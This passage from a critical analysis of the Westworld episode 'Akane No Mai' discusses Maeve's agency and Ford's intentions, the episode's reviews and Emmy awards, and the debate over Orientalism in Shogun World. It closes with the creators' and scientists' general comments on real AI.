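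Akane's "because of you" supports her, but the order of events supports her less. Akane killed the emissary before Maeve told her anything about the parks, and Shogun World was already in disorder when Maeve arrived. Newton also told ET that Akane's attachment to her story affects Maeve in the following episodes, so the two seem to influence each other.

In "Phase Space", Tanaka, who commands the Shogun's army, blocks the group's road out. Maeve begins to take control of him, but Musashi stops her and challenges Tanaka to a duel. Akane begs Maeve to use her magic to help Musashi, but Maeve does not intervene. "We each deserve to choose our fate," she says, "Even if that fate is death." Musashi cuts off Tanaka's hand and lets him die by ritual suicide.

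This is a real change from the slaughter in the camp, and she holds to the principle while a friend is in danger. However, she states it only after someone else has stopped her from breaking it. Paste goes further and counts the duel among the scenes where Maeve wields "apparent omnipotence", since the two men fight only because she allows it. That is a little harsh, though nobody there could have stopped her if she had changed her mind. Musashi won, so viewers never learn whether she would have.

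Maeve's dealings with Lawrence in the following episode are perhaps a better model, although she turns to persuasion only because she fails to command him. She gets him to remember how the Man in Black treated him and his family in earlier loops, then leaves the decision to him. Lawrence shoots the man, and TV Tropes describes him as doing so of his own free will.

### What Ford intended

All of Maeve's choices are open to doubt because Ford, who wrote her escape, might have written her return as well. He might have chosen where the list of steps on Bernard's tablet ended to make her believe she had left the script. In its review of "Akane No Mai", Cinema St. Louis asked whether she was in control of herself or still in one of Ford's loops.

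In "Vanishing Point," Ford appears to Maeve while she lies cut open on the table in the Mesa. He tells her that he had "a tale of escape" in mind for her, in which she would ride far away to freedom. "Still, I underestimated you," he says. She stayed to save her child. He admits that he was wrong to try to force her to escape, and says, "I should have just... opened a door." Cranmer (2018), in *Westworld 2.09*, takes this to mean Ford never suspected that her urge to save the girl would override her instructions.

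This strongly supports Nolan's view of the train, and the support extends to Shogun World, which Maeve would never have entered if she had followed Ford's plan. Martín Gracia's objection still stands, though, because Ford says in the same speech that he gave his hosts a view of the world that reflected his own. He may have failed to predict Maeve's decision and still be responsible for much of what went into it.

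Ford is also not very reliable about choice. He forces Bernard to carry his message to Maeve, and he unlocks her core directives as he delivers it. Elsewhere in the episode, he warns Bernard that his colleague Elsie Hughes will betray him. Bernard finds a gun in his hand, and Ford tells him, "I merely offer you choices."

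## How critics, scholars and the creators read the episode

### Ratings, reviews and awards

About 1.55 million people watched "Akane No Mai" when HBO first showed it, roughly the same as the week before. Critics mostly liked it. Rotten Tomatoes' *Westworld* counts 36 of 40 reviews as favourable, or 90%. Rotten Tomatoes' *Season 2* gives the whole season 86% from 470 reviews, a difference of only one or two critics in a sample of 40. The percentage counts mild approval the same as strong praise, so the episode's average score of 8.29 out of 10 is a better guide to how warm the reviews were.

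Vulture's review was probably the warmest. Its pseudonymous reviewer, Film Crit Hulk, gave the episode five stars and called it the "best episode yet of the entire series", largely because it told a "contained, straightforward story". Birth.Movies.Death's *Westworld Review* (2018) also praised the simpler storytelling. It said the season had started to follow one main story a week and only touch on one or two others, which made for "a less frustrating viewing experience". The relief is understandable, since viewers had been keeping track of two timelines and Bernard's scrambled memory.

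SlashFilm also found the episode breezy, but suspected that the showrunners had added side trips because the main plot wouldn't fill ten episodes. *Get to the Next Screen* (2018), an essay on the whole season, names "Akane No Mai" and "Kiksuya" as the two best episodes, but says they belong to the storyline with the least connection to the season's themes and the least effect on its main conflict. The claim about the main conflict is hard to reconcile with the finale, in which Hale uses a copy of Maeve's ability against hundreds of hosts.

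Cranmer, reviewing for Criminal Element, thought the episode might be "the first turkey in the series". He found Maeve's new power too convenient, but his main complaint was that he felt nothing. Viewers meet Akane and Sakura, have to take their bond on trust and see it end within the hour. He had already sat through one mother-and-daughter story, and he found the Shogun's death merely gruesome. He thought the setting contained "everything but the kitchen sink" of Japanese culture. He concluded that the episode would disappoint people who watched for the ideas but would be near the top of the list for those who watched for gore and sex.

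Cranmer has a point about Sakura, who gets very little to do before she dies. The episode relies on viewers' existing feelings about Maeve's search for her own daughter, and that can't work on someone who has tired of the search. His remark about ideas is less convincing, since in this episode one host has her lover's personality rewritten and another takes over the minds of a camp full of soldiers.

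Some complaints about the writing came from people who enjoyed the episode. Paste's *Westworld Sets Its Warrior Women Loose in “Akane No Mai”* gave it 7.6 but objected that Sizemore keeps explaining the doubles when viewers can already see them. It also criticized the ninja fight as too dark and too quickly cut to follow, though it said the same darkness suited the love scene between Dolores and Teddy. Cinema St. Louis singled out Karl Strand's line, "How did all these disparate threads come together to create this nightmare?"

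Den of Geek, which called the episode masterful, ingeniously suggested that when a character says something trite, the fault may lie with the series' writers or with Sizemore, since even the most self-aware host has only the dialogue options in its head. This theory is weak because no cliché spoken by a host could count against it. It also can't excuse Strand's lines, because he is human. Rebecca Hawkes of the Daily Telegraph, in a line excerpted by Rotten Tomatoes, concluded from the episode that writers on a deadline can't help plagiarising themselves.

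The awards went to the craft departments and to Thandiwe Newton. According to the Television Academy's *Westworld*, eight of the series' 21 Emmy nominations in 2018 were for "Akane No Mai", and no other episode received more than two. The eight were for costumes, production design, hairstyling, make-up, score, music supervision, sound editing and sound mixing. The episode won for hairstyling and non-prosthetic make-up at the Creative Arts Emmys, the ceremony for mostly technical categories. The Academy nominated neither the script nor the direction.

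Newton won Outstanding Supporting Actress in a Drama Series. The award isn't for a specific episode, but each nominee submits one for voters to judge, and AwardsWatch's *2018 Emmys* lists "Akane No Mai" as hers. She speaks Japanese in much of it.

### Orientalism in Shogun World

Every Japanese character in the episode is a geisha, a warrior, a ninja or someone who obstructs them. Colleen Laird of the University of British Columbia makes the most serious case against this portrayal in *What is This Place* (2021), which calls it Orientalism, the Western habit of imagining an exotic East and defining the West by contrast with it. Edward Said's 1978 book *Orientalism* made the term current. Laird's title quotes Maeve in the first-season finale, who asks "What is this place?" only when she sees samurai practising with swords, although she has already walked through laboratories full of mutilated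 hosts.

Laird argues that *Westworld* presents a world that has got past race but in which Japan remains foreign. Black and white characters live side by side in a reimagined Civil War West, and slavery has become something that humans do to machines. In Laird's reading, Maeve finds her true voice in Shogun World, along with the conscious self that will help her lead other hosts to theirs, so a Western character discovers who she is through an imagined Japan. Laird finds this ironic in a series that supposedly has no racial hierarchy, since the Japanese bodies are there for the Western ones to define themselves against.

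The plot supports much of this. Maeve fails to command the first Japanese host she meets, but by the end of the episode she can silently command a crowd of them. She learns to do this by using Japanese hosts, who die in large numbers. The story leaves Shogun World after the next episode, and Akane stays behind.

The claim about Maeve's conscious self is weaker. According to Nolan, she made her first free decision on the train, a season earlier. The power she discovers in Shogun World was in her own code, and no Japanese character teaches it to her. Akane's refusal to be woken is the only moment when a Japanese character hears Maeve's idea of freedom and rejects it. It is hard to tell how Laird would read that scene, because she set out her case in the abstract of a conference paper, which doesn't discuss individual scenes.

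Reviewers had anticipated this kind of objection three years before Laird's paper. In Bleeding Cool's *How Westworld's 'Akane No Mai' Evades Cultural Appropriation*, a writer who had been both apprehensive and excited about Shogun World calls this the best episode of the series. The writer answers "Absolutely" to the question of whether it contains Orientalism, and would normally balk at a show whose only Japanese characters were geishas, samurai and ninjas. But the writer argues that the Orientalism makes sense here, because all the Delos parks exist to fetishise other cultures and the Japanese stock figures are copies of Western ones.

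Bleeding Cool also quotes Rinko Kikuchi, who had talked to TheWrap through an interpreter. She had noticed small mistakes, such as the way a character wore a wig, but thought the creative team respected Japan. She was honoured to act on such an elaborate samurai set, which even Japanese productions now struggle to afford. She thought it was to the show's credit that people were discussing cultural appropriation at all. Her answer is generous, and she was promoting her own episode, but it is the only view in this debate from a Japanese member of the cast.

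Paste points to an early joke in which Felix's colleague assumes Felix can talk to the samurai, and Felix replies that he is from Hong Kong. The review takes the joke as an admission that the situation is terrible, and credits the series with giving "unexpected autonomy to its fetishized hosts". But it also says Shogun World is exactly the lazy writing under an ethnic coat of paint that some viewers may have feared.

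Within the story, the stereotypes are there because Delos wanted an exotic Japan to sell and Sizemore was in a hurry. This doesn't really answer Laird, who objects to what Maeve gets out of Shogunworld. HBO's writers planned that part, not Delos or Sizemore, so they can't defend it as a satire on theme parks.

Faucheux, in *Review of WESTWORLD, Seasons 2-3*, published in the Science Fiction Research Association's journal, comes close to the opposite view. She calls the episode "metafictive", or fiction about fiction, and ranks it among the season's strongest. She thinks one of the best things about the season is that it gives power to characters whom ideas about race and gender had made passive, citing this episode and "Kiksuya" as examples. The men and women also swap roles. Teddy, the gunslinger, becomes the gentle lover who can't follow his partner into violence, a part Westerns usually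 give to a woman.

Lisa Joy had described a similar aim in a radio interview that May. She said westerns had never explored their female characters in much depth and tended to sort them into sinners and saints, so the women were the most exciting territory left. She added that she and Nolan had finished the scripts before the #MeToo movement began.

Faucheux and Laird may both be right, since they are looking at different characters. Akane gets the better of the Shogun for about a minute before his guards force her to her knees. Maeve then saves her and takes the new power into the rest of the season.

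### What Nolan and Joy said about real AI

That interview aired on 14 May 2018, six days before the episode, so neither of them was discussing Shogun World. In WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI*, the presenter Jeremy Hobson asked whether they expected artificial intelligence to develop as it does in the series. Nolan replied, "No, not at all," and called *Westworld* "a flight of fancy, and a parable, more than anything else." He expected conversational assistants like Siri and Alexa, narrow systems that sift data, and the algorithms that determine what people see on social media.

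Social media algorithms worried him most. He called social media a dress rehearsal for AI, a test of whether people would build AI responsibly when no government agency was assigned to oversee it. "We've just failed badly," he said. He joked that the world would be lucky to have *Westworld*'s problem instead of the Facebook feed, and that he would welcome robot overlords who looked like Evan Rachel Wood or Thandiwe Newton.

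Joy agreed that human-looking machines weren't the main danger. She thought an intelligence without a body could fool people into trusting it with their data and do more damage than one confined to a physical form. She also called the series a cautionary tale about hubris. Inventors tend to assume they will always be able to control what they create, and she wasn't sure anyone should rely on that assumption.

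Maeve begins giving commands without speaking in this episode, which resembles the bodiless intelligence Joy described, but Joy was talking about companies and personal data. Her point about control fits the episode better, since Sizemore spends most of his time discovering that his storylines no longer unfold as he wrote them. However, that point applies to the whole season, and Joy made it in answer to a question about what hosts learn from guests.

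In an interview with SFX magazine around the launch of the season, Nolan came closer to the episode's subject, though he did not mention the episode. GamesRadar reports him saying that the hosts now had something like free will and the question was how they would use it. Maeve had begun to manipulate her own code, and "she gets to choose which of those pieces she wants to hang onto". He wondered how much the hosts would value their relationships "even if their relationships threaten their survival". Akane answers that about as clearly as anyone in the series when she kills the emissary, and again when she kills the Shogun while surrounded by his guards.

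In the same interview he called technology a double-edged sword and said that "disruptive", a favourite word in Silicon Valley, was at best neutral. He expected AI to go very badly if people were no more careful with it than they had been with social media.

### Scientists and a security specialist on the series

Two days before the episode aired, the radio programme Science Friday interviewed the roboticist Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and the neuroscientist Steve Ramirez of Boston University, who also spoke about *Westworld* in general. In the programme's *Consciousness At The Center Of ‘Westworld’s’ Maze* (2018), Murphy said that people in her field usually think about initiative, meaning how much to delegate to a machine, rather than about building consciousness. A machine might do only what it is told, choose its own method, or be allowed to refuse or suggest something else.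 In every case, she said, the programmers have set a boundary.

For that reason she didn't expect self-awareness to emerge by itself. "We don't know how to write that code," she said, and didn't foresee anyone writing it. She much preferred the hosts' loops. Engineers already used scripts for common events, such as booking an appointment, and she compared these to little screenplays. She also liked Ford's speech about there being no threshold at which a mind becomes fully alive, because researchers in her field had found a spectrum of abilities with no sudden jump.

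Only part of Murphy's argument about initiative still holds up. It rests on the assumption that a person has written down what a machine does and where it stops. Developers now train their most capable systems on huge amounts of data, and nobody explicitly programmed much of what those systems do. This doesn't make them conscious, but it does mean that a behaviour can appear without anyone knowing how to write the code for it.

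Ramirez was more willing to believe in conscious machines. His gut feeling was that they would "definitely" be possible one day, though their experience probably wouldn't be much like a human's. He put his worry about a robot takeover at perhaps 1%, partly because such stories assume that the robots would want to take over. The return of Maeve's and Dolores's erased memories interested him because he thought scientists could study whether a memory that seems lost is still there and can be brought back.

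Avi Chesla, who founded the cybersecurity firm Empow, made the remark that bears most directly on "Akane No Mai." In July 2018 an interviewer for Winter Is Coming's *Westworld* asked him whether one machine could control another with no human prompting at any stage. He said it was technically possible, but only if a human had programmed it to. That describes Maeve's position fairly well, since people at Delos built the link between the hosts and two technicians gave her administrative privileges. Chesla wasn't talking about her, however, and he picked Akecheta's story as the most important moment of the season.

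He was not worried about real robots. If one did something unexpected, he said, that was "a design issue, not a robot-on-the-loose issue". He said robots could not take over until they became self-aware, which he believed would require biological parts. Until then, he thought engineers should set limits on machines and shut down any that broke them. Delos had taken both precautions, but its rule against harming guests failed, and Maeve had the explosive in her spine removed.
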